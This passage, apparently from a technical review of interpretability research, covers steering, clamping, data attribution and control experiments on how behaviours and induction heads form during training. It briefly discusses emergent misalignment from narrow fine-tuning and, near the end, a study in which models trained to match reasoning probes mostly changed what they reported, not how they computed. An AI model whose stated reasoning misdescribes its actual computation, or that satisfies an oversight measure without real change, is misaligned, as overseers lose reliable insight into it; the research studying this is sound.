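Mixing in other data weakened the traces. In one model with a false belief, adding an equal amount of ordinary text to the fine-tuning text was enough to make the agent fail. Using fewer fine-tuning documents also weakened the traces, but the model then learned the false fact less well. The developers suspect that the traces come from overfitting to a narrow set of texts.

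Narrowly fine-tuned models are therefore easy test cases. Their activations differ strongly from the earlier model's even on unrelated text, so almost any method that compares activations has a good chance of finding the difference. Steering along it will then tend to reproduce the training material, which makes step 2 of the argument nearly automatic. In ordinary post-training, by contrast, developers mix many kinds of data, and the feature behind one new behaviour may be a small change among thousands.

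Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was relatively easy. They already knew what the misbehaviour was and had prompts that elicited it, and the fine-tuning was so brief and narrow that the misaligned features were among the most obvious changes. Nobody has yet established whether emergent misalignment depends partly on the kind of overfitting that produces such obvious changes.

### Recovering a reasoning model's advantage

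Researchers can express the effect of steering as a share of the whole gap between two models. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* for reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. They suspected that a base model can already perform the individual steps, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal, and that training mainly teaches it when to use them.

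They first used small SAEs to sort the sentences in each reasoning model's output into 5 to 15 categories. For each category, they trained a vector that makes the base model more likely to predict the reasoning model's next token. They then built a hybrid in which the base model writes the solution while the reasoning model processes the same text. When the two models disagree on the next token, the hybrid uses the reasoning model's activations to determine the category and adds that category's vector to the base model's activations. Otherwise, it outputs the token they agree on. The score has the form of an insertion share, with accuracy as the behaviour measure.

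The revised paper, published in 2026, reports average recoveries of about 76% for four models trained by reinforcement learning and 11% for four trained to imitate another model's reasoning. The first figure matches the paper's table of results on three mathematics benchmarks. The second matches only the average over two of them, and including the third reduces it to 8.5%. The contrast remains large, and it also appears in three reasoning models that share the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B:

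| Reasoning model | Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | Hendrycks-MATH | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 93.6% | 59.8% | 49.2% | about 12% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Imitation | 31.8% | 14.8% | 12.5% | 23–24% |
| QwQ-32B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 29.1% | 14.3% | 16.3% | 22–29% |

The hybrid recovers nearly all of ORZ-32B's advantage on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and half to three fifths of it on the two harder benchmarks.

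The team ran controls on two of the models trained by reinforcement learning, where the full method recovered about 77% of the gap. With random vectors of the same length, the hybrid did worse than the base model. With the right vectors but randomly chosen categories, it recovered only 20–28% of the gap. The recovery therefore depends on both the vectors and the choice of category.

These shares reflect the whole arrangement, including a trained reasoning model that intervenes whenever the base model is about to write something different. The researchers argue that a handful of vectors, applied to a small fraction of tokens, cannot supply the answers. This is true of the vectors alone, but the reasoning model's choices of vector could also carry information. In a 500-token solution with 10% of tokens steered, it makes 50 choices among as many as 15 vectors, which is in principle more than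 enough to specify a numerical answer. It is some reassurance that the imitation-trained models recovered much less, even though they gave their base models the same kind of help, usually on more tokens.

A low recovery is also harder to interpret than a high one. Venhoff and colleagues concede that the result for imitation-trained models could reflect either new reasoning mechanisms or a failure to find good vectors for existing ones. A more direct test of the claim that reinforcement learning teaches timing would have a classifier decide when to steer, using only the base model's activations and no reasoning model. If recovery stayed near 76%, the vectors and a learned rule for using them would suffice to produce most of the improvement.

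## Changing the training run itself

Steering, ablation and transplants all act on saved checkpoints. To test whether a component's formation caused a behaviour to change during training, researchers need a second training run in which they prevent the component from forming. They can also make it form earlier or later and check whether the behaviour changes earlier or later too.

Editing old checkpoints cannot replace this second run, because removing a head at step 5,000 leaves a network that has already trained with it for 5,000 steps. The resulting damage may overstate the head's role in development, because other heads could have learned the same function if it had been absent from the start. The damage may also understate that role, because anything the head helped to form remains after its removal.

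### An architecture that makes induction easier

Olsson and colleagues added an experiment of this kind to their timing evidence on induction heads. An attention head finds positions by comparing a query computed at the current position with a key computed at each earlier one. In the "Mrs Dursley" example, a one-layer model's key at "Dursley" contains no information about the word before it, so a head at the second "Mrs" cannot identify "Dursley" as the word that followed the first.

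The team changed how every head computes its keys:

$$\tilde k_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $k_j$ is the ordinary key at position $j$, $\alpha$ is a number that each head learns, and $\sigma$ converts it to a value between 0 and 1. The new key, called a smeared key, can contain information about the previous token as well as the current one, so one layer is enough for induction.

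The researchers reasoned that if induction heads were the main mechanism of in-context learning, one-layer models should now acquire it, and deeper models might acquire it sooner. If the heads were only one of several major causes, part of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time. In the experiment, one-layer models did acquire in-context learning, and models with two or more layers acquired it earlier than before.

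An intervention that makes a skill appear earlier is usually easier to interpret than one that removes it, because general damage to a network can remove a skill but is unlikely to make it appear sooner. However, smeared keys give every head information about the preceding token, which heads can use for purposes other than induction, such as recognising two-word phrases. The experiment therefore shows that access to the preceding token affects when in-context learning develops, but induction is only the most obvious of several possible explanations. The team rated this evidence as weak for large models, where the change made less difference.

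### Clamping activations from the first step

A more selective method is to hold chosen activations at ideal values throughout training while the rest of the network learns as usual. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) call this clamping in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* They trained two-layer, attention-only transformers with eight heads per layer. Each input was two handwritten characters with random labels, followed by a third character of the same class as one of them. The model had to give the matching label. For a while it picked one of the two labels it had seen, so its accuracy was 50%. Then induction heads formed and accuracy rose abruptly to 99.99%.

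To find out what caused the abrupt transition, the researchers kept only one head in the second layer and clamped different steps of its computation.

| Clamped from the start | Effect on the loss during training |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Plateau, then a transition lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| A first-layer head's attention to the previous token | Similar |
| The whole first-layer step | Sharper transition, about 75,000 iterations |
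| Copying the label to the output | Short plateau, then a transition of about 50,000 iterations |
| The first-layer step and copying | Close to a smooth exponential fall |
| The first-layer step and matching | Smooth exponential fall |

Singh and colleagues concluded that three subcircuits interact. The first-layer subcircuit attends to the previous token and copies it forward. The matching subcircuit uses this information to find the character that matches the last one. The copying subcircuit passes the label found there to the output. The transition largely disappeared when the network had only matching or only copying left to learn, but remained when it had to learn two of the subcircuits together.

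The researchers explain this with a model in which three quantities are multiplied. In its simplest form, the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-abc)^2$, and gradient descent pushes $a$ upwards in proportion to

$$(1-abc)\,bc$$

The push is about 0.01 if all three quantities are 0.1, but 0.9 if $b$ and $c$ are already 1. Each subcircuit is nearly useless until the others exist, so all three develop slowly at first and then speed one another up.

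The subcircuits also explained why the full network's transition came later on datasets with more classes of character or more possible labels. With more classes, the network learned matching more slowly, and with more labels it learned copying much more slowly; in each case, the speed of learning the other skill didn't change. Earlier work had concentrated on matching and often assumed that copying was easy.

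The same study also compared clamping with editing checkpoints. The researchers took saved checkpoints from an ordinary run, gave the induction head a perfect attention pattern at each one, and measured the loss. Copying seemed to develop abruptly. But when the head had the perfect pattern from the start of training, the network learned copying smoothly and quickly. The edited checkpoints showed when copying developed in the ordinary run, but only the clamped run showed that it developed late because matching was not yet in place. The series of ablations that Nanda's team used to study grokking can likewise show when a change happened, but not why.

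Training runs can also test whether a skill depends on a particular head. Singh and colleagues trained the network again from the same initial weights, with seven of its eight second-layer heads switched off throughout. Whichever head remained, the network eventually learned the task almost perfectly, although later than the full network did. In the ordinary run, head 3 emerged first and became the strongest. Its formation probably helps explain when the skill appeared, but the network would have learned the skill without it.

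The results of clamping depend on how researchers do it. When the team copied the first-layer weights from a finished network and trained only the second layer, it learned much faster if the weights came from a run with the same seed as the second layer than if they came from either of two other seeds. Networks with different seeds store the same information along different directions, so the second layer may start out better suited to some copied weights than to others. The team therefore clamped activations instead of weights. But forcing every first-layer head to attend to the previous token slowed learning severely, possibly because some of those heads normally help with copying.

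### Training only the parameters of an induction head

A researcher can also freeze everything except the component and see whether it still forms. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues did this in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), using a simplified transformer with two attention layers and a final linear layer. The task was again to find an item's label. If each item is a vector of length $D$, the model has $28D^2$ parameters, or 114,688 for $D = 64$. They proved that training explores only 19 dimensions of the parameter space, whatever the value of $D$.

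The proof assumes that the items, labels and position markers have the same distribution after any rotation. The average gradient must then also be unchanged by rotation, so each block of a weight matrix can take very few forms. For example, the block that compares items with items can only be a multiple of the identity matrix. The proof also assumes that all weights start at zero and that every update uses the average gradient over the whole data distribution. The weights therefore have the required form at the start, and each update preserves it. Nineteen numbers, one for each permitted form, are enough to describe the network.

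In experiments, only three of the 19 numbers became large. The first makes each label attend to the item before it, the second makes the final item attend to the correct label, and the third outputs that label. These steps are much the same as those performed by the three subcircuits in Singh's experiments. When Muşat and colleagues allowed only these three numbers to change, the induction head still formed, slightly earlier than before.

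In this setting, then, the induction head can form without another mechanism developing first. This does not show that the model needs an induction head to solve the task. To test that, one would hold the three numbers at zero and train the other 16. The simplifications may also limit how well the theorem applies to language models. Words are not distributed symmetrically in every direction, and in the simplified model each layer writes to its own part of the residual stream, so components never have to share space.

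The team also proved that when these three numbers are the only learnable parameters, they always emerge in a fixed order, and the time until the induction head forms grows with the square of the context length. Researchers can therefore predict how the delay should change before training the model, which timing studies usually don't allow.

### Penalising syntactic attention

For a language model trained on ordinary text, where ideal activations to clamp are hard to specify, researchers can instead add a term to the training loss that rewards or penalises a pattern of attention. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) used this approach with masked language models like BERT, which learn by filling in missing words. Some of their attention heads come to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object, a pattern the paper calls syntactic attention structure.

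In ordinary training, this structure appears abruptly during a steep drop in the loss. It then levels off while the loss keeps falling, and the model's grammatical ability improves in a second transition. Both transitions also appear in continuous measures, so they do not depend on an arbitrary threshold.

To test whether syntactic attention contributes to grammatical ability, the researchers trained models with a loss of the general form

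$$\text{loss} = \text{loss on missing words} + \lambda \times \text{syntactic attention}$$

A positive $\lambda$ suppresses the structure and a negative one encourages it. According to Barez and colleagues, suppressing it delays the grammatical ability that normally follows. The delay supports a claim about when the ability develops.

The paper also reports that suppressing syntactic attention for only a short time improved the resulting model. Its explanation is that networks tend to learn simple strategies first, and that syntactic attention competes with other useful strategies during training. If this is right, a structure can help one ability develop but hold back others by forming early. A single run with permanent suppression would not reveal this, so the duration of an intervention matters as well as its target.

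A penalty is less precise than a clamp. Singh and colleagues point out that a penalty acts on learning through the loss, while clamping changes the activations themselves. A strong penalty may also slow learning in general, which would delay the learning of grammar for a reason unrelated to syntactic attention. One way to check would be to compare the penalised and ordinary models at the same loss on missing words, as well as at the same training step.

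### Removing or repeating training data

It is also possible to leave the network and its objective alone and change the data. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, searched for the training samples that help a particular attention head to form, then removed or repeated them. To find these samples, they used influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one sample had slightly more weight in training. Their score for a sample $z$ is

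$$I(z) = -\,\nabla_{\theta_h} L(z)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_{\theta_h} f$$

Here $\theta_h$ is the head's parameters, $L(z)$ is the model's loss on the sample, and $H$ approximates the curvature of the training loss. The function $f$ measures how well the head performs its task. For an induction head, $f$ is how much the head's output raises the logit of the correct token in repeated random sequences.

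For example, suppose a head has a single parameter. A small increase in the parameter lowers the loss on the sample at a rate of 3 and raises $f$ at a rate of 2, and the curvature is 6. The score is $-(-3 \times 2)/6 = 1$, which is positive, so giving this sample more weight should strengthen the head.

The formula's derivation assumes that the model has reached a minimum of its training loss, which is not true early in training. The scores are therefore only a guide to which samples matter, and Chen and colleagues tested them by retraining. They used Pythia models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters and focused on the period when the heads form. For the smallest model, they scored all 1,024,000 samples from steps 1,000 to 1,999. They then ran training without the updates from the 100,000 highest-scoring samples, and separately with extra copies of those samples inserted at step 900.

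Removing the samples delayed or weakened the induction heads, and repeating the samples made the heads form sooner. The same was true of previous-token heads, which supply induction heads with information. Removing or inserting the same number of random samples had little effect.

Many of the highest-scoring samples were extremely repetitive, including XML files, LaTeX and strings such as "AczgAczgAczg", so any repetitive text might have worked as well. To test this, the team built a control set with the same inserted two-token and three-token sequences, matched for entropy and source type. The control set had a weaker effect than the selected samples, so the method had found more than short repetitions.

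Head scores eventually reached similar levels whether the team removed or repeated the samples. In another test, induction heads kept developing even when the team ignored 95% of the samples during part of the period. The selected samples therefore affect how fast the heads form, but the heads can form without them because ordinary text also provides enough of the same signal.

The team also measured in-context learning on Wikipedia text, using nearly the same metric as Olsson's team. Removing the samples weakened both in-context learning and the induction heads, and repeating them strengthened both. The paper describes this as direct causal evidence that the heads contribute to in-context learning.

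But the team intervened on the data, not directly on the heads. Repetitive text may strengthen every mechanism that uses earlier context, including those that don't involve induction heads, so the heads and in-context learning could rise and fall together without either affecting the other. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such confounders remain possible. Combining their method with clamping would be more informative. If repeating the selected samples improved in-context learning just as much while a clamp kept induction heads from forming, the improvement would have to come from another mechanism.

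### Side effects and substitutes

Intervening on training changes more than the target. Barez and colleagues describe experiments by Borkar and others in which deleting some personal information from the training data made models more likely to memorise what remained. Adding one person's information increased memorisation of other people's by a factor of about 7.5. Someone who checked only the deleted information would miss the first effect.

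Testing the model's other abilities helps to detect side effects. Chen and colleagues found that repeating high-scoring samples left factual recall and loss on ordinary text practically unchanged in three Pythia models. Intervening in both directions also helps. If blocking a component delays a behaviour and making the component form earlier brings the behaviour forward, general damage can't explain both results, although a common cause still can, as the experiments on repetitive text show.

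A substitute mechanism can make an important component look unimportant. When Singh's team switched off head 3 and six others, the remaining head took over. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, changing the data lowered one head's induction score by 0.26 but raised the scores of other heads. But in the smallest model, Chen and colleagues found that the heads' scores mostly changed in the same direction.

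Because another head may take over when one is blocked, an experiment can block a role instead, for instance by penalising an attention pattern in any head where it develops. This tests whether the behaviour needs some head of this kind, which is more interesting than whether it needs a particular one. However, a broader block is more likely to disrupt unrelated learning. When a substitute does appear, its delay still shows how much earlier the behaviour arrived because the original component formed.

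### What a second run costs

Nearly all this evidence comes from small models. Singh's ordinary training runs took about seven minutes each on a 2018 laptop. The experiments with Pythia used about 800 GPU-hours, and the team did not retrain models larger than 160 million parameters because of the compute required. The team also scored training samples for OLMo-2-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, which took 384 GPU-hours, but did not test the scores by retraining. Repeating a frontier model's pretraining with one component blocked would be far too expensive, and a convincing experiment would need several such runs.

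Small models may still be a guide to larger ones. Chen and colleagues used a language model to extract patterns from the 14-million-parameter model's highest-scoring samples and to write programs that generate similar text. Adding this artificial text to training raised induction scores by 10% to 16% at all four sizes. In the largest model, the score rose from 0.508 to 0.558, but only to 0.521 when the patterns came from that model's own samples. This suggests that the same kinds of text help induction heads form across an elevenfold range of sizes. Frontier models are thousands of times larger, and the exchange of roles between heads at 160 million parameters is a reason to expect new complications.

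Researchers can save compute by branching, which means restoring a checkpoint from shortly before the component forms and continuing training both with and without the intervention. Some of the Pythia experiments continued from official checkpoints in this way. A branch from step 1,000 to step 3,000 takes 2,000 of Pythia's 143,000 steps, or 1.4% of a full run. Five branches with the intervention and five without would take 14%. Compared with starting again, branching saves even more compute when the behaviour appears late in training.

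The branches have to share the same optimiser state (the running averages that help determine each update), and the control branch should receive the data in its original order. Developers often release the weights without the optimiser state or the data order. A branch also inherits everything the model learned before the split, so it cannot show whether a precursor that formed earlier was necessary. If a branch ends too soon, researchers may mistake a delay for a permanent loss.

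Repeating the experiment with different seeds shows whether the result depends on one run's history. Changing the data order after the split adds some variation for little compute, but the branches still share their early training. Independent runs from scratch are better but practical only for small models. Chen and colleagues found that their ranking of samples was stable across seeds, but they retrained with the official Pythia seeds, so their results are weaker evidence of how much the effect on the heads varies between runs.

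Fine-tuning is much shorter than pretraining, so developmental claims about it are easier to test, even in large models. Barez and colleagues describe work in which researchers limited how much of an undesirable trait a model acquired by steering it along the trait's direction during fine-tuning. OpenAI could run a similar experiment on the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o. It could fine-tune the model on bad advice while holding the feature at its original activation on every token, then compare the result with runs that do the same to other features. If misalignment appeared in every run except the one that held the toxic persona feature in place, that would be good evidence that the feature's rise helped to cause the misalignment.

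## Controls that separate a real attribution from an artefact

In the proposed experiment on GPT-4o, the runs that clamp other features are the control. Without them, a drop in misalignment might only mean that clamping any feature disrupts fine-tuning. Interventions can mislead in many other ways, most of which also have a control that would expose the mistake.

### Choosing components by their results

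A researcher who ablates all 144 heads of a small model and reports the largest effect will probably overestimate it. Suppose no head matters, but the choice of prompts adds noise to each measured effect, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in logit difference. The largest of the 144 effects will typically be about 0.26. On new prompts, the same head's effect will be zero on average.

A researcher can avoid overstating a component's effect by choosing components on one set of prompts and measuring their effect on another. The test prompts should use different names and sentence templates, as Dahiya and Blondin's did, because a head may matter only for one wording. Any other setting she adjusts should also be chosen on one set and tested on another. If she tries five layers with eight steering strengths each and reports the best combination, she has picked the highest of 40 noisy results.

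Choosing the two checkpoints whose scores differ the most can also introduce this bias. Measurement error has probably lowered one score and raised the other, making the total change look too large. If the true change is 0.4 but the measured change is 0.5, a component that contributes 0.2 gets a share of 40% instead of 50%. Scoring both checkpoints again on new prompts removes the part of the error that comes from the prompts.

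### Effects that many components would have

Ablating enough of a network harms almost any behaviour, and inserting weights from a better-trained checkpoint may improve many behaviours at once. The usual control is to repeat the intervention on the same number of random components, but this control is often too weak. Attention heads with large effects tend to have large outputs, and replacing a large output disturbs the network more, whatever information it carries. Suppose that ablating ten selected heads lowers the logit difference by 1.5, ablating ten random heads lowers it by 0.2, and ablating ten other heads from the same layers with equally large outputs lowers it by 1.2. Most of the selected heads' effect then comes from their output size and layer.

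If the control heads are matched so closely that they do the same job as the selected heads, a real mechanism will look no different from the controls. A second kind of control avoids this problem by testing the same component on a different behaviour. Heads selected for indirect object identification may be important, but they don't specifically explain that skill if ablating them damages subject-verb agreement just as much.

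With many control sets, the comparison becomes a statistical test. If there are 200 control sets and the selected heads are no different from them, the selected heads have a 1 in 201 chance of beating them all. Researchers should report the margin as well as the rank, because the selected heads may win only narrowly, as they did in one of Dahiya and Blondin's models.

### The same method on an untrained network

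An interpretability method can produce plausible results that have nothing to do with training. The most direct check is to run the method on an untrained network.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on three randomised versions of each. One version was the model at step 0, before any training. For the other two, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread, but in one of these they kept the trained weights that convert tokens into vectors and back.

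For 100 features from each SAE, a language model wrote an explanation of what activates the feature, then used it to judge whether highlighted tokens in other texts activated that feature. In many settings, especially with the larger networks, the scores for randomised networks were close to those for trained ones. Training some of the SAEs on 1 billion tokens instead of 100 million gave similar results.

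A further control suggests why SAE features from an untrained network can get high scores. When the researchers gave a trained model a new random vector for every occurrence of a token, the scores fell to near chance. An untrained network still gives each token a fixed vector, and its random layers preserve enough of that vector for an SAE to find a feature for a single word. For example, one feature in the 6.9-billion-parameter model at step 0 fires on "trainers", whether the text is about tennis, medical simulators or running shoes. Such features get high scores because they are easy to explain.

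The trained and randomised networks did differ in how many tokens activated a feature. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is 0 bits if one token accounts for all of a feature's activation and 3 bits if eight tokens contribute equally. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models and stayed lower in randomised ones. The team claims only that high explanation scores don't establish that SAEs have found something of interest in trained models, not that SAEs find nothing of interest there.

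A feature in the final model may be well explained but not come from training. Pythia's step-0 checkpoints make it easy to look for a similar feature in the untrained model. If one is there, a researcher who attributes a behaviour change to the feature needs other evidence that training changed how the model uses it.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the SAE instead of the language model. In one baseline, the feature directions stayed at their random starting values, and the SAE learned only when to activate each feature. In another, the weights that determine when a feature is active stayed random. In a third, directions could move, but only within a cosine similarity of 0.8 to their starting values. On activations from Gemma 2 2B, these baselines came close to fully trained SAEs:

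| | Baselines | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted edits to the model's behaviour | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The last row matters most because researchers often treat a successful edit as causal evidence that they have found the right feature. However, the third baseline is less random than it sounds. A direction can have a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random starting value and 0.6 to a direction the SAE has learned.

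Artificial data allow a clearer test because the true features are known. Korznikov and colleagues generated 3,200 equally common features in 100 dimensions. A BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three features. A TopK SAE, which allows a fixed number of active features for each input, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the other three types recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent features. BatchTopK crosscoders avoid some false "chat-only" labels, but if they share this weakness, they may still miss a rare feature behind a newly learned behaviour.

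### What to put in a component's place

The result of an ablation can depend on what replaces the component's output. Suppose a head adds 4 units along some direction on half of the prompts and 6 on the other half, and later layers use the difference to choose a name. Setting the output to zero removes this information, but it also removes the 4 units that are always present, which later layers may depend on. Replacing the output with its average, 5, keeps the constant part but gives later layers a value the head never produces.

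A third option, resampling, replaces the head's output with its output on another random prompt, so the inserted value is always one the head produces. In this example, though, half of the replacements are the same as the original value, and the other half point to the wrong name. The measured effect therefore reflects misleading information as well as missing information.

If zeroing has a large effect and the other two replacements have little, the model probably depends on the constant part of the output and not on the information the output carries about the prompt. The average output also changes during training, so ablating a head in an early model by inserting its average from the final model is partly a graft. For a support claim, the average should come from the checkpoint being tested.

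### A patch that creates its own path

Even resampling can produce unnatural activations if it replaces only one direction and leaves the rest unchanged. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrated this with a network that has one input $x$ and three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\,h_2 + 1\cdot h_3$$

The output always equals the input. The third unit carries the signal. The output ignores the first unit. The second unit is always 0, but a nonzero value would affect the output.

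Suppose the input is 1, so the hidden units are $(1,0,1)$, and a researcher patches in activations from a run with input 5, which are $(5,0,5)$. If she replaces the third unit, the hidden units become $(1,0,5)$ and the output is 5, as expected. But suppose she patches along the direction $v = (1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, which leaves the third unit alone:

$$(1,0,1) + \big[(4,0,4)\cdot v\big]\,v = (1,0,1) + (2,2,0) = (3,2,1), \qquad y = 2\cdot 2 + 1 = 5$$

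The output is again 5 because the patch took a difference from a unit that doesn't affect the output and used it to switch on a unit that is inactive for every real input. The network therefore only appears to store its input along $v$.

Makelov and colleagues studied GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. They used gradient descent to find a direction in the layer 8 MLP that would make the model treat the two names as if their order were reversed. Patching this direction lowered the logit difference by 46.7%, but patching the whole MLP layer raised it by 8%. The direction therefore seemed important even though the layer was not.

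The matrix that produces this layer's output ignores at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions of its activations. When the team removed the ignored part of the direction and patched along the rest, the logit difference fell by only 13.5%. A direction from the residual stream passed the same check, with an effect of 140.7% before the removal and 127.5% after. An effect above 100% means the patched model prefers the wrong name on average. An edit can activate an unused path, and the paper suggests this as a reason why Hase and colleagues could edit a fact in layers that did not seem to store it.

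Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They think such results simply reflect how networks spread information over many units. They also applied the check to the third unit of the small network, which carries the signal. The part of this unit's direction that affects the output is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and patching with this vector changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5, so the check would wrongly reject this unit.

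The original patching formula assumes a vector of length 1, but this calculation uses a shorter one. If the vector is rescaled to length 1, the output is 5 and the third unit passes, but so does the supposedly illusory direction. The check therefore fails to separate the two in this network, with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the distinction is artificial here, because rotating the hidden units would swap the directions' roles.

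Wu and colleagues also find the evidence from GPT-2 small weak, because patching the MLP direction made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases. The original paper argues that several components of a circuit usually contribute to the same signal, so one that nearly halves the logit difference is important even if it rarely changes the answer on its own. That seems right, but it doesn't show whether the model normally uses this direction, and the result for the whole layer is a better guide to that. If replacing all of a layer's activations does not weaken the behaviour, a large effect from one direction inside it is poor evidence that the layer is responsible, unless other parts of the network are compensating.

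### Compensation after an ablation

Ablation understates a component's role when other components compensate for its loss (self-repair), as the backup heads in GPT-2 small did for the name movers. The backup heads' outputs change in the same run, without further training, because the residual stream they read lacks the name movers' usual contribution. Makelov and colleagues cite a 2023 study by McGrath and others as evidence that whole-component patching in large language models can miss important components because of self-repair.

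Suppose the logit difference rose by 4 during training, and a head contributes 2 to the final value. If later heads add 1.5 when it is missing, ablating it lowers the logit difference by only 0.5, which is 12.5% of the change instead of 50%. To detect this compensation, a researcher can ablate the head while holding later components at their outputs from the intact model, or ablate the suspected backups as well. The 50% is the head's direct contribution, while someone who wants to remove the behaviour needs to know the 12.5%, which is what the model loses without the head.

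Compensation can also distort a series of ablations over training. If backups develop between step 10,000 and step 50,000, ablating the original head will have less effect, even if the head's own contribution has not changed. The head would then wrongly appear to be losing its role.

### More than one circuit that fits

An attribution that passes all these controls may still not be the only one possible. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the usual criteria single out one explanation, using networks small enough to check every candidate. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

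The researchers first listed every circuit in the network that gave the right output on all inputs by itself, and found many. They then interpreted the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, and found that a single circuit allowed several interpretations. For example, suppose a neuron's activation is the sum of the two inputs, so it can be 0, 1 or 2. If any value above 0 counts as "on", the neuron computes OR. If only 2 counts, it computes AND, and if only 1 counts, it computes XOR.

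The team also tested whether they could use interventions to choose between explanations. They started from a candidate algorithm and looked for neurons that behaved like its intermediate steps when activations were swapped between inputs. They tried this with two algorithms for XOR on the same network. Both matched it perfectly, each in several different places.

Calling a circuit "the circuit responsible" for a behaviour implies that no other circuit would suffice, but the usual tests only show that this one does. The same problem affects attributions of changes during training. If one set of heads has an insertion share of 90%, other sets that nobody has tested may do as well. Repeating the search with the first set excluded is one way to find them. If a completely different set also reaches 90%, neither set is the only explanation. Components that appear in every successful set are the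 safest to name.

The researchers could search exhaustively only because their networks were tiny, so their results do not show how many alternatives exist in a language model. They also point out that one could accept several explanations if each predicts the network's behaviour or helps to control it. For someone who wants to suppress a behaviour, any set of components that reliably does so may be good enough. But someone who claims that training used particular components needs a reason to prefer that set over the others.

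### Whether a second search finds the same circuit

If several circuits fit about equally well, small changes in the data or method may determine which one a search returns. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured how much this happens in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version, using tasks that involved indirect object identification, subject-verb agreement and choosing a later year.

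Researchers created 100 new datasets for each task by sampling from the original prompts with replacement, and repeated the full circuit search on each. They also paraphrased prompts, varied how they corrupted them, and changed technical choices such as whether to average a connection's scores by mean or median. The circuits were highly unstable under nearly all of these changes. Better estimates of a connection's effect would only partly solve the problem, because the effect itself varies between prompts. The researchers found this variation by calculating the exact effect of every connection in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, without the usual gradient approximations.

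The cutoff adds to the instability, as it probably did for the Pythia circuits. Suppose two connections have average effects of 0.30 and 0.29, each with a standard error of 0.05, and only the stronger one makes the cutoff. If the errors are independent, the weaker connection will score higher in about 44% of new samples.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) introduces a scoring method called CEAP. When the prompts were resampled, the circuits CEAP found overlapped with each other at least as much as those found by the standard gradient method, and reproduced the model's behaviour about as well. The paper also reports that different sentence templates activate different circuits in the same model, so a circuit averaged over several templates may not describe what the model does on any of them.

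Comparisons between checkpoints need a baseline for how much the results vary at a single checkpoint. Suppose the circuits found at steps 5,000 and 50,000 have a Jaccard similarity of 0.6. If two searches at step 50,000 on different samples of prompts also have a similarity of 0.6, there is no evidence that training changed the circuit. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that SAEs trained from different random starting values can learn different features, so comparisons between dictionaries need a baseline too. Training two SAEs with different seeds at the same checkpoint would show how many feature births and deaths to expect when the model has not changed.

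Formal hypothesis tests address only part of this problem. According to Méloux and colleagues, Shi and others introduced tests in 2024 to assess how faithfully a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, but these tests take the circuit as given. Passing one is evidence that the circuit is faithful, but it doesn't show that another sample of prompts would lead to the same circuit.

### When training targets the measure

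A measure of what happens inside a model becomes harder to interpret once someone trains the model to improve that measure. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues, September 2026) studied whether a model's written reasoning matches how it reaches its answer. For example, when multiplying 34 by 27, a model may write the partial products 238 and 680 and then their sum, 918. To test whether the model uses these numbers, one can change 238 to 241 and see whether it now writes 921. The researchers trained a linear probe to predict the result of this test from the model's activations. They used other probes for questions that require combining two facts and for questions with misleading hints.

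They then trained three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters each to make the written reasoning agree with the probes. Agreement rose significantly in 25 of 27 combinations of model, task and training method. The models might have changed how they computed their answers or only how they described the computation. They might also have learned activations that satisfied the probes without changing either.

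To tell these apart, Hong and colleagues intervened before and after training and measured how often the output changed.

| Task | Intervention | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | Change the written partial products | 29.0% | 72.0% |
| Combining two facts | Replace the internal representation of the linking entity | 61.2% | 64.5% |
| Misleading hints | Remove the hint | 59.5% | 62.7% |

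Multiplication was the only task in which the models depended much more on the steps they wrote down. In the other two, the main change was in what they reported. They more often stopped claiming to have combined facts or followed a hint when the probe indicated that they had not.

The percentages in the table overstate the change in multiplication because they cover only cases that had moved towards agreement during training, which is another example of selection on the outcome. If the researchers pick cases where the probe changed from "not using the partial products" to "using them", a test that the probe was trained to predict should show an increase even if some of those changes are noise. The whole test set is better evidence, and it shows the same pattern with smaller changes.

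The team also checked the gains with tools it had not used in training. For the two-fact questions, the most effective method raised Qwen3-8B's agreement score from 0.511 to 0.712 when measured with the probe, but only from 0.390 to 0.484 when measured with a tool that translates activations into tokens. The second gain was less than half the first, though in some other combinations the second tool showed a larger gain than the probe.

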